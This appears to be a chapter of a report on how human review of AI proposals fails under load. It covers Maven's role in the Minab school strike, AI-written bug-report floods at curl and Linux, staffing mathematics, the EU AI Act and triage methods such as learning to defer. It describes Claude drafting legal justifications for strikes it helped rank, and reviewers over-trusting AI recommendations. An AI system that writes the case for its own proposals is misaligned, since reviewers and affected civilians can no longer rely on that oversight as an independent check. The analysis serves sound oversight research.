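### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, this was ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven, but the guide gives no source for the comparison.

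Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Its AI models draw boxes around possible targets, and the software compares the aircraft or missiles that could strike each one. A user can then order the strike from the same screen. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives such a draft has the same problem as a reviewer whose AI system writes the reasons for its own proposals.

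Claims that Maven lets a few people do the work of many date back to exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The exercises ended more than a year before the attack on Iran, and the quoted passage doesn't cover mistakes. If 20 people match the output of 2,000, each is also responsible for about a hundred times as many targets.

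Maven's supporters reply that the software takes over clerical work and leaves people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose each target once took 97 minutes of data collection and three of analysis, and the software cuts collection to about ten minutes. Commanders could then have a team spend about 90 minutes analysing each target and handle as many as before, or keep analysis at three minutes and handle nearly eight times as many.

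Before the attack on Iran, US commanders wanted more targets. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for settling the target list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Officials directly involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, who asked not to be named, said that staff now took several minutes to prepare lists of proposed targets, compared with hours in past conflicts.

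Many people had to approve a target before launch. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in the sequence the military calls the "kill chain", and Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when.

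The time any of them spent on a single target is not public. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure how long each review took, because staff prepared targets beforehand and many people worked at once.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on the first day. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

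The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026, that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

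The officials described several missed chances to catch the error. Some Centcom staff, they said, relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams that assess the risk to civilians by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

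Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon says its inquiry is still under way. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, and in October 2026 advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the congressional elections at the earliest.

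A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, adds that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles hit what their operators aimed at, and the error was in choosing the target. The mission said the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

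The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The UN mission and the Pentagon officials also describe the intelligence differently. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that the mission found the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials described an old entry in a database. Both may be true, but a reviewer would have needed a recent satellite image to check the old entry and a second source on the commander's location to check the other information.

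No published official finding establishes that AI caused the strike. Officials who know the Pentagon inquiry say that over-reliance on AI contributed. Theirs is the most direct account available, but they spoke anonymously and could share only some of the details. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. The director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the missile almost certainly struck the coordinates it was given. He saw the school's closeness to a military site, rather than the AI, as the main problem. Former US military officials blamed people, because people had supplied Maven with the old data.

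These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The false entry was years older than the attack, and nobody has produced evidence that an AI model mistook the school for a base. AI could still have contributed by turning a bad entry into a recommended target within minutes, and by giving staff the impression that the entry had already been checked. The officials allege this second effect, which would be automation bias.

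Minab looks like an error that a competent person would catch with ten minutes to check but miss with only one, because anyone who looked could have found the walls, the soccer pitch and the website. But lack of time cannot fully explain it. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had no war to prepare for, and the correction still did not reach the database in the next seven years.

### Overload or orders to hurry

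In the ten-reviewer example, the institution does not control how many proposals arrive. This fits the SBA, which did not choose to receive 4.5 million applications in eleven days, but it fits the wars badly. According to the officers, the Israeli army set the score that put a person on Lavender's list. American leaders decided how many targets to hit on the first day. Commanders whose reviewers cannot keep up can ask for fewer targets. The Pentagon also chose to cut its civilian-harm teams before the attack. When one institution sets both the number of proposals and the number of reviewers, overload is as much a result of its policy as a cause of what went wrong.

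The loan programme is therefore the best of the three tests of the overload argument, but it does not isolate the effect of overload. A shortage of time can explain why the SBA wanted batches, but it explains less well why the agency told loan officers to approve people who had failed an identity check when the officers already had the files open. The SBA may have cared more about paying quickly than about stopping fraud, and it might have given the same instruction with half as many applications. The end of the batches does not settle whether overload was the cause, because by then the first wave had passed, the staff had grown and the inspector general had complained.

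In all three accounts, pressure reached the reviewers mainly through their managers. The SBA ordered a function that removed the examination, so its team leaders had no chance to grow careless. The Israeli officers said they had permission to skip the evidence, and Centcom planned without its civilian-harm team. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, let dangerous commands through one at a time, and fewer of them refused as the prompts piled up. An office that tests only whether its reviewers are alert could miss this danger, since the important change may be a new instruction about what an approval requires.

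These cases cannot show how often a crisis weakens review. Auditors examined the loans because so much money had gone missing, and reporters examined Minab because children had died. An office that kept its reviews intact through a surge would not attract that scrutiny. One school among more than 1,000 targets does not give an error rate unless someone checks the other targets. None of the accounts reports what share of errors reviewers caught.

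The witnesses also have their own interests. An officer who regrets a bombing campaign may describe the checks as worse than they were, and military officials may prefer to blame software or staff cuts rather than commanders. Palantir, which sells the software, has an obvious reason to blame the data. The loan report draws on documents that do not depend on memory, which is a good reason to give that case more weight than the other two.

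Huang could separate workload from other causes in the appeals courts because nine other circuits had no surge of immigration cases. The SBA's records might allow a similar comparison. Applications with up to two minor fraud alerts could go into a batch. If those with three went to a loan officer, the two groups would have differed in little besides whether a person looked at them. Comparing how often loans in each group later proved fraudulent would then show roughly how much the review helped during a real emergency. For Minab, the corresponding evidence would be how long anyone at Centcom had the file on the school open before approving it, and how many other proposed targets reviewers turned down that week.

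## Adding reviewers during a surge

The most obvious remedy for overloaded review is more reviewers. The SBA increased its staff more than fivefold in 2020, but it would still have needed weeks to read the applications from the first eleven days. An agency can use queueing theory to calculate fairly exactly how many reviewers a surge requires, but finding capable people in time is much harder.

The *square-root staffing rule* starts from the load, a, which is the number of reviewers that the arriving work would keep busy on average. The number of reviewers needed, s, is

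s = a + β√a

The first term covers the work itself, and the second adds a margin for times when proposals arrive in bunches. A larger β (beta) lowers the chance that a proposal has to wait. The margin grows with the square root of the load because random ups and downs partly cancel. If every proposal found a free reviewer, the number of busy reviewers would vary around a with a standard deviation of √a, so quadrupling the load would only double the standard deviation.

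On an ordinary day, the ten reviewers in the example carry a load of 8. The margin is 2, so β is 2 ÷ √8, or 0.71. In the crisis, 320 proposals an hour at 6 minutes each make a load of 32. The rule gives 32 + 0.71 × √32 = 36, so four times the volume needs about 36 reviewers, not 40. The Erlang C formula gives the waits for different numbers of reviewers.

| Reviewers in the crisis | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
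|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.97 | 80% | 4.8 minutes |
| 34 | 0.94 | 64% | 1.9 minutes |
| 36 | 0.89 | 39% | 35 seconds |
| 40 | 0.80 | 12% | 5 seconds |

With 36 reviewers, about two in five proposals have to wait, the same share as on the ordinary day, but the mean wait is half as long. If all 36 are as good as the original ten, they catch 86% of bad proposals and miss about 0.9 an hour, compared with 3.4 for ten hurried reviewers. Even with enough staff to examine proposals properly, 0.9 an hour is four times the ordinary rate, because adding reviewers doesn't reduce the number of bad proposals.

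Using 36 reviewers instead of 40 may be too few. A team of 36 can process 360 proposals an hour, so a surge one-eighth larger than forecast would use up its whole margin. If unfamiliar cases took 7 minutes instead of 6, there would be enough work for 37.3 reviewers. A team of 36 would then face a queue that grew without limit, while a team of 40 could still keep up. The rule also assumes that proposals arrive independently. If they came in groups of ten, as they might when one event sets off ten alerts, swings in the workload would be about 2.3 times as wide and the margin would have to grow from 4 reviewers to about 9. The 36 reviewers are only those on duty at any moment, so an office that reviews around the clock in eight-hour shifts would need at least 108 people.

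### When the extra reviewers arrive late

The calculation so far has all 36 reviewers working when the surge begins. Suppose instead that the extra 26 arrive after four hours. If the original ten keep to 6 minutes per proposal, they will have cleared 400 of the 1,280 that came in, and 880 will be waiting. The full team can then process 360 an hour while another 320 arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 40 an hour and takes about 22 more hours to clear. Each further hour of delay adds five and a half hours to the recovery.

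A larger team would recover much faster, because every reviewer beyond the 32 needed to keep up with arriving work works on the backlog. Forty reviewers would clear it in 11 hours, and 54 would clear it in four. An office that expects extra reviewers to arrive late should therefore call in more than the square-root rule gives.

Late help is still useful after a short surge. The ten reviewers would need 33 hours to recover from a three-hour surge alone. If 26 colleagues join them an hour after it ends, the group finishes in a little over two more hours.

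The original ten reviewers could avoid a backlog by rushing until more reviewers arrive. In four hours they would miss about 14 bad proposals, whereas a full team would have missed three or four. Rushing could be better or worse than making 880 decisions late, depending on what the proposals do.

Training causes the same kind of delay, but a much longer one. If newcomers need two days before they can judge anything, and the surge continues day and night, 10,560 proposals will be waiting when they start, and clearing them would take 11 more days. In practice, an office would approve or drop most of the proposals rather than let such a queue build, so reviewers who need two days of training protect it only against crises that last for weeks.

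### What newcomers can catch

The least certain number in this calculation is how many errors newly drafted reviewers miss. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced readers resisted wrong advice less than half as often as very experienced ones, which gives some reason for concern. The US patent office gives its newest examiners about twice as many hours per application as its most senior ones. That is a staffing policy, not a measurement of skill, but if new reviewers also needed twice as long as regular ones, the review desk would need 52 of them instead of 26.

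Newcomers do not have to be very good to be worth adding. Ten regulars who hurry through all 320 proposals catch 47% of the bad ones. With 26 newcomers on the desk and 6 minutes for each proposal, the team would match that rate even if the newcomers caught a little under a third of the bad proposals they reviewed. If the newcomers found errors at half the regulars' pace, they would catch 63%, and the whole desk would catch 70%.

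These figures leave out the time that newcomers take from regulars. Suppose each newcomer asks a regular one question an hour, and each conversation takes 6 minutes. Counting both people's time, the 26 conversations use 312 minutes every hour, or about five reviewers' work. The desk then has about 31 reviewers for a load of 32, and its queue starts to grow again.

Evidence from cases where reviewers were added is mixed. Reversals in the Second Circuit rebounded when new judges arrived, but those judges had long legal careers behind them. The SBA's expansion is closer to adding reviewers in an emergency, but its 15-minute goal could have made experienced staff hurry too, so it is unclear how much inexperience contributed to its cursory reviews.

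An office can reduce the uncertainty by training reserve reviewers before a crisis. If 26 people from other departments each reviewed proposals for one hour a week, they would cover 26 of the 400 hours that ten full-time reviewers work each week. The practice would maintain their skills, and the office could plant errors to measure how many they catch before it has to depend on them. This works only if their departments can spare them in a crisis. In a hospital under cyberattack, the staff who understand the network well enough to review proposals may be busy rebuilding it.

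### Security reports at curl

In 2026 open-source software projects faced a flood of AI-written security reports, each claiming that the software had a flaw an attacker could use. The flood lasted for months, long enough for projects to add reviewers if they could find any. A report is not quite a proposal, since nothing happens if nobody reads it, but someone competent still has to judge it because an unread report may leave a real flaw open.

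One of these projects is curl, free software for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps thirty billion installations. When curl received three or four security reports a week, his blog, daniel.haxx.se, described a security team of seven experienced maintainers (the people who look after the code) who sent a first response within an hour on average. By May 2026 more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to his post *The pressure* (2026). He was spending nearly all his working days on them. For each one he had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and draft a public advisory.

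Most of the new reports deserved a careful reading. The project had stopped paying rewards on 1 February to discourage careless AI-written submissions. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that the share of reports describing a confirmed vulnerability had returned to 15–16%, about the level before AI tools became common, and that many of the others described ordinary bugs. A team can reject junk quickly, but a detailed and plausible report takes time to check even when it is wrong.

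The curl team did not get more reviewers. Stenberg wanted the companies that use curl to pay for additional developers, but he wrote that in the short term it was "a little late" for help because the team already had more work than it could handle. This fits the problem of newcomers' questions, since the people who would have had to bring in new colleagues had no time.

The curl maintainers reduced the work instead of adding reviewers. From 1 July to 3 August they accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team rested, caught up on other work and knew of no emergency during the month. Other security teams he belonged to took no break, and the reports they received slowed little.

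The pause risked delaying the response to a serious report. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A similar report sent on 1 July could have gone unread for almost five weeks. A flaw this serious was unlikely to be reported during the pause, since the last one the maintainers had rated so severe dated from October 2023, but better AI tools may make such discoveries more frequent.

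The relief did not last, and in October Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the key maintainers were overloaded and close to their limit. From 26 October, the project required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone could help assess them, and kept only the serious ones private. More than 90% of past submissions fell below the serious level. Stenberg conceded that a public report takes as much work as a private one and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaw, but he hoped to spread the work over more people.

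On 5 November, an automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities tested the new arrangement. It came from an Anthropic service that scans open-source code, which curl had joined. Stenberg added the reports to the public list over several days to ease the load. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg credits curl's maintainers with the verdicts, so the episode doesn't show that outsiders took over much of the judging.

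The maintainers reached those 45 verdicts within days, but eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote his account. CNCF, the foundation that supports Kubernetes and other cloud software, describes the same pattern across projects, with a surge of reports first overwhelming the people who sort them and then the people who write and release fixes. Adding reviewers to sort reports may only move the backlog to the people who fix the bugs.

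### A larger team at the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has many more maintainers than curl. In 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior maintainers, said it received about one AI-hallucinated security report a week (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025). After the reports became accurate, he said the kernel could handle the increase because its team was much larger and widely distributed (Briefly, *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore*).

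Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports, citing a slide by Kroah-Hartman, that developers found about 500 vulnerabilities in the cycle for version 6.9, roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. Maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. A large team evidently helps, but it did not keep up with a fourfold rise in vulnerabilities.

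The kernel's security mailing list also received many duplicate reports, which extra reviewers could have answered faster but not prevented. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list* quotes him as saying that list members spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had already fixed the bug. Reporters could not see one another's private messages, so they could not tell when a bug had already been reported.

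*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the kernel project later changed its rules so that bugs found with AI go through the public process with no period of secrecy. An office could similarly merge proposals that arise from the same event before they reach a reviewer. AI tools may also take over some of the repair work. *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, though somebody still has to review each fix.

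### When every office calls the same people

Offices can share a reserve of reviewers cheaply if their crises come at different times. Suppose ten offices each need 26 extra reviewers in a surge and share a reserve of 52, enough for two offices. If each office has a 5% chance of a surge on any given day, independently of the others, the reserve falls short on only about 1% of days. But if one shock hits all ten, they need 260 reviewers, five times the reserve.

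The flood of security reports was a shock of that kind. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects were seeing the same trend, people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, and people with the problem were more likely to answer, but it shows that many projects needed the same scarce experts in the same months. Stenberg sits on several other security teams, so a project-by-project count of available experts would include him more than once.

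People outside the affected projects are a better source of help. CNCF asks companies to free expert employees from other work and to pay for professional services that sort vulnerability reports. These experts are already trained, but their employers have to release them while facing the same wave of software fixes. A shared reserve of AI reviewers at banks or hospitals would have the same weakness in a pandemic or a widespread cyberattack. It would work better if it drew on regions or industries that the crisis had not affected.

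### Staffing duties in the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 26*) will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not specify how many people they need or limit the number of cases each person reviews. Organisations may arrange their own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the system's provider has specified.

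Article 26 does not make clear whether "necessary support" includes enough time to review each decision, though a regulator might argue that it does. The provider's instructions may be a firmer basis for requiring that time, because Article 26 also requires organisations to follow them. If the instructions limited each reviewer to ten proposals an hour, customers would have to staff accordingly, but a provider that wants to sell a fast system has little reason to set such a limit.

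For some systems that identify people, Article 14 requires at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*. The rule doesn't limit how many decisions each person may check, and in a surge it doubles the work. If every proposal in the example needed two separate reviews, the load would be 64 and the square-root rule would call for about 70 reviewers. An office that kept its staff at 36 would have to halve the time for each review.

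These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendment kept the wording on competence, training, authority and support, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Until the new dates, an office that meets a surge with untrained reviewers does not breach Article 26.

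## Choosing which proposals people review

An office that cannot find 26 more reviewers can still choose how its ten reviewers spend their time. *Triage* is a rule for choosing which proposals people review, and in what order. The SBA used such a rule in 2020, when its software sent the most suspicious loan applications to an officer and the rest into batches. Triage helps only if the rule identifies where the errors are, which is harder in a crisis.

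### Three ways to spend 600 minutes

In the crisis, the ten reviewers have 600 minutes each hour for 320 proposals, of which 6.4 are bad on average. They could spend about 1.9 minutes on every proposal, or pick 100 at random and examine each for the full 6 minutes. They could also rank the proposals with a risk score, perhaps based on the AI system's own confidence, and give 6 minutes to each of the 100 with the highest scores. If they examine only 100, the other 220 take effect unread unless the office holds them back.

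The table shows the share of bad proposals each plan stops. The middle column uses the catch-rate curve from the original example. The right-hand column assumes that a reviewer must read for 1.5 minutes before they can find any error.

| Plan | Errors caught | Errors caught if reading in takes 1.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all 320 | 47% | 12% |
| Full review of a random 100 | 27% | 24% |
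| Full review of the riskiest 100, which hold 80% of the errors | 69% | 62% |
| Full review of the "riskiest" 100 when the score is no better than chance | 27% | 24% |

If the reading time is left out, reviewers catch more bad proposals by dividing their time equally among all proposals than by examining a random sample. They find far more in the first minute on a proposal than in the sixth, so it helps to move a minute from a well-examined proposal to an unread one, provided that the two are equally likely to be bad.

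If a good risk score places 80% of the errors in its top 100 proposals, about 5.1% of those proposals are bad, compared with 0.6% of the other 220. A reviewer is then more likely to find an error in the sixth minute on a top-100 proposal than in the first minute on any of the others, so reviewers catch the most errors by ignoring the other 220 entirely.

A risk score that developers build from data on ordinary days may not work in a crisis. If it does no better than chance, the 100 highest-scoring proposals contain only 31% of the errors, and reviewers catch no more than they would in a random sample. For reviewers to catch as many errors as they would by giving every proposal equal time, the top 100 must contain at least 54% of the errors. A proposal in that group must then be about two and a half times as likely to be bad as one outside it.

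An office may not know whether its score still works. Giving every proposal equal time catches 47% of the harmful ones either way, while ranking by score catches 69% if the score works and 27% if it has failed. On average, ranking catches more unless the score is more likely than not to have failed. But a score can also do worse than chance if an attacker has learned how to keep harmful proposals out of the top 100.

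Reading time reverses the order of the two plans that use no score. When each proposal takes 1.5 minutes to read, equal time leaves less than half a minute for finding errors and catches 12% of them, half as many as the random sample. The two plans are level when reading takes about one minute. At 1.5 minutes, examining a random 150 proposals for 4 minutes each does slightly better than either plan, catching almost 27%. An office therefore loses little by ranking proposals that take time to understand, because even reviewing by a score that has become no better than chance catches twice as many errors as looking briefly at every proposal.

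### Which cases gain most from a person

A risk score ranks proposals but does not account for differences between reviewers. *Learning to defer* is a machine-learning method that trains a system to decide some cases itself and hand others to a person. In rejection learning, an older method, the system hands over the cases it is least confident about. Learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do better, since reviewing a case that both would get wrong wastes the person's time.

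Most such methods don't account for workload, so they send every case to one expert if that expert outperforms the system and all other experts on every kind of case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that limits how many cases each expert receives.

- A classifier estimates how likely its own verdict on each case is to be correct.
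- A second model estimates how likely each expert is to be correct on that case. It learns from past decisions and needs only one expert's verdict per case, whereas earlier methods assumed that every expert had judged every training case.
- A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, such as a day's cases.

The solver chooses the assignment that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | case i, decision-maker a) × A(i, a)

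Here A(i, a) is 1 if decision-maker a gets case i and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, either the classifier or an expert, and expert j gets a fixed number of cases, Hⱼ, from the batch. Alves and colleagues also weight each training case by the cost of misclassifying it, because accepting a fraud usually costs more than refusing an honest customer.

Choosing by the sum can send an expert a different case from the one a risk score would. Suppose an expert has room for one more case. The classifier is 85% likely to be right about case A and 60% about case B, while the expert is 95% likely to be right about A and 62% about B. A risk score would send the expert case B, where review raises the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, but the solver sends case A, where review raises it by ten.

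The design suits a crisis in two ways. The office sets the limits when it assigns cases, not when it trains the system, so if half the staff fall ill, it can enter new limits and run the solver again. The classifier also learns from all the cases, including those that experts usually handle. Some other methods let the classifier neglect those cases, and Alves and colleagues argue that this makes a system fragile, because when people are unavailable it has to decide the cases it is worst at.

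They tested the method on a public dataset of a million synthetic applications to open bank accounts, generated from real, anonymised ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, which nine simulated analysts and a classifier then shared. A formula set how often each analyst made mistakes on each type of application. The second model learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. Six scenarios varied the number of alerts and the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake.

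The method produced lower costs than an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. The average saving was 8.4%. The paper's cost figures imply a saving of about 13% over assigning alerts to analysts at random, and of 18% to 31% over leaving every alert to the classifier.

The test provides little evidence about overload. Nine simulated analysts each took about a tenth of the alerts, so together they still reviewed about 90% of them, and simulated analysts don't tire or hurry. The method also depends on a record of each person's past decisions, which an office would not have for newly recruited staff.

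*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, tested tighter limits by simulating 50 analysts who could take at most a fifth or a half of the cases. The simplest rule used only the fraud score. It declined the riskiest 5% automatically, gave the next riskiest to analysts at random until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this rule beat two versions that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes, possibly because the training data contained too few frauds to learn from. The predictive versions sometimes did better when the analysts were easier to model, for example when they all relied heavily on the system's score.

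The simple rule reduced the loss due to errors from 918 to about 750 on the paper's scale, and the result was almost the same whether analysts could review a fifth of the cases or half. Nearly all the benefit of human review in this simulation therefore came from a small share of the cases. That is encouraging for triage, but it holds only while the score stays informative.

### A bar that moves with the queue

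Fixed quotas don't account for the waiting that each extra case causes. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model expert review as a queue. A language model answers questions one at a time and gives a confidence level for each answer. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to the experts, who are assumed to be always right. It incurs a penalty for every wrong answer it accepts, every review, and every round a question waits.

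If the system knew how accurate the model was at each confidence level, the best rule would be to send a question to the experts whenever

h < 1 − M/c

where h is the probability that the answer is right, c is the cost of accepting a wrong one, and M is the full cost of adding one more question to the queue. M includes the review itself and the extra waiting it causes later. It grows as the queue gets longer, so the bar falls, and an answer that would get a review on a quiet morning goes through unread on a busy afternoon. The sensible reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model also checks less as congestion grows. Here the rule makes that choice openly, so a manager can see where the bar is and change it.

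In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for a round of waiting. A question arrives every round, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, a shortage close to that of ten reviewers who can properly examine 100 proposals out of 320. With these penalties, the paper's formula for the highest possible bar gives about 69%, so the system would never ask an expert about an answer more likely than that to be right, even with nobody waiting. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 25 instead of 1, the highest bar would be about 99%. How much people review therefore depends on the penalties, and an office that copied them from an ordinary day might set them badly wrong for a crisis.

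In practice, the system's accuracy is unknown at the start and has to be estimated from the experts' verdicts. Answers accepted without review produce no verdicts, so if a few lucky reviews make a confidence level look reliable, the system stops sending those answers to experts and the mistake goes undetected. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the lowest accuracy compatible with the evidence. The system treats a confidence level with few reviews as unreliable and keeps sending its answers to experts, as far as the queue allows, until the evidence improves.

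They tested this on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, using Alibaba's small Qwen language models. The confidence level was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On the mathematics problems, agreement was a useful guide to accuracy, and a rule that used the confidence level without adjustment generally did well. On the medical questions, agreement was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The unadjusted rule led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on the medical questions as the best version of the learning method, measured across 100,000 questions.

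The learning method assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes, but a crisis might change it. The estimate pools all past verdicts, so thousands from ordinary days would outweigh the first few hundred from the crisis. It would therefore be slow to show that high confidence had become a poor guide to accuracy. An office could give recent verdicts more weight or restart the count when conditions change, but Saketos and colleagues tested neither.

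### When the US stopped analysing every software flaw

In April 2026, the US government adopted triage on a large scale for its National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known software flaws. Analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to entries, and security teams use these details to decide what to fix first. The analysts faced the same shortage of time as people who review AI proposals, although the entries are not AI proposals and still appear in the database if no one analyses them. AI tools that find flaws have added to the number reported, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026).

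The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, blamed the volume of submissions. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST's analysts processed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but 48,171 new entries arrived, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The analysts' utilisation was therefore about 1.15, so the backlog grew despite their record output.

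Poor management made the overload worse. The analysts are contractors, and their contract lapsed in February 2024 although NIST had two years' notice, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), which summarises an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The auditors also found that severity scoring, one of the two tasks that took most of the analysts' time, was largely unnecessary, because nearly 80% of submissions already came with a score and another agency was also producing scores. Before an office decides which cases to leave unreviewed, it can check whether its reviewers are repeating work that others have already done.

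Since 15 April 2026, NIST has routinely analysed only three classes of entry, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* defines:

- flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed in a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day of their listing
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data

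All other entries get the lowest priority, with no date for analysis. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the submitter had supplied one. It moved every backlogged entry published before 1 March 2026 out of the queue, unanalysed, and into a category called "Not Scheduled". It may analyse some of these when it has time. The backlog contained no flaws from the CISA catalogue, because NIST had always handled those first.

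NIST concedes that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE" (a publicly cataloged software vulnerability). Users can email NIST to request an analysis of one the criteria missed, but this only helps if someone already suspects that it matters.

The rule for exploited flaws can take effect late. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) describes a study by the security firm VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws. Flaws added to that list in the first half of 2026 were listed a median of 80 days after publication. A flaw outside the other two classes could therefore go unanalysed for weeks, until attackers had used it. But attackers are known to have used only about 1% of the flaws published in that period, so analysing every entry meant spending most of the effort on flaws with no known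 attacks.

@IT's *NISTのCVSSは本当に正しい?* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, describes the security company Volerion's check of the rule's first two months. Of 13,441 new entries, 38% fell outside the three classes. Of the 8,342 inside them, 1,583 were still waiting for analysis. The median time to analyse an entry, not counting those still waiting, fell from more than ten days in January to under two in June. The analysts still fell behind in weeks when new entries jumped. With fixed classes, the workload grows during a surge, whereas the bar in Saketos and colleagues' model would have fallen.

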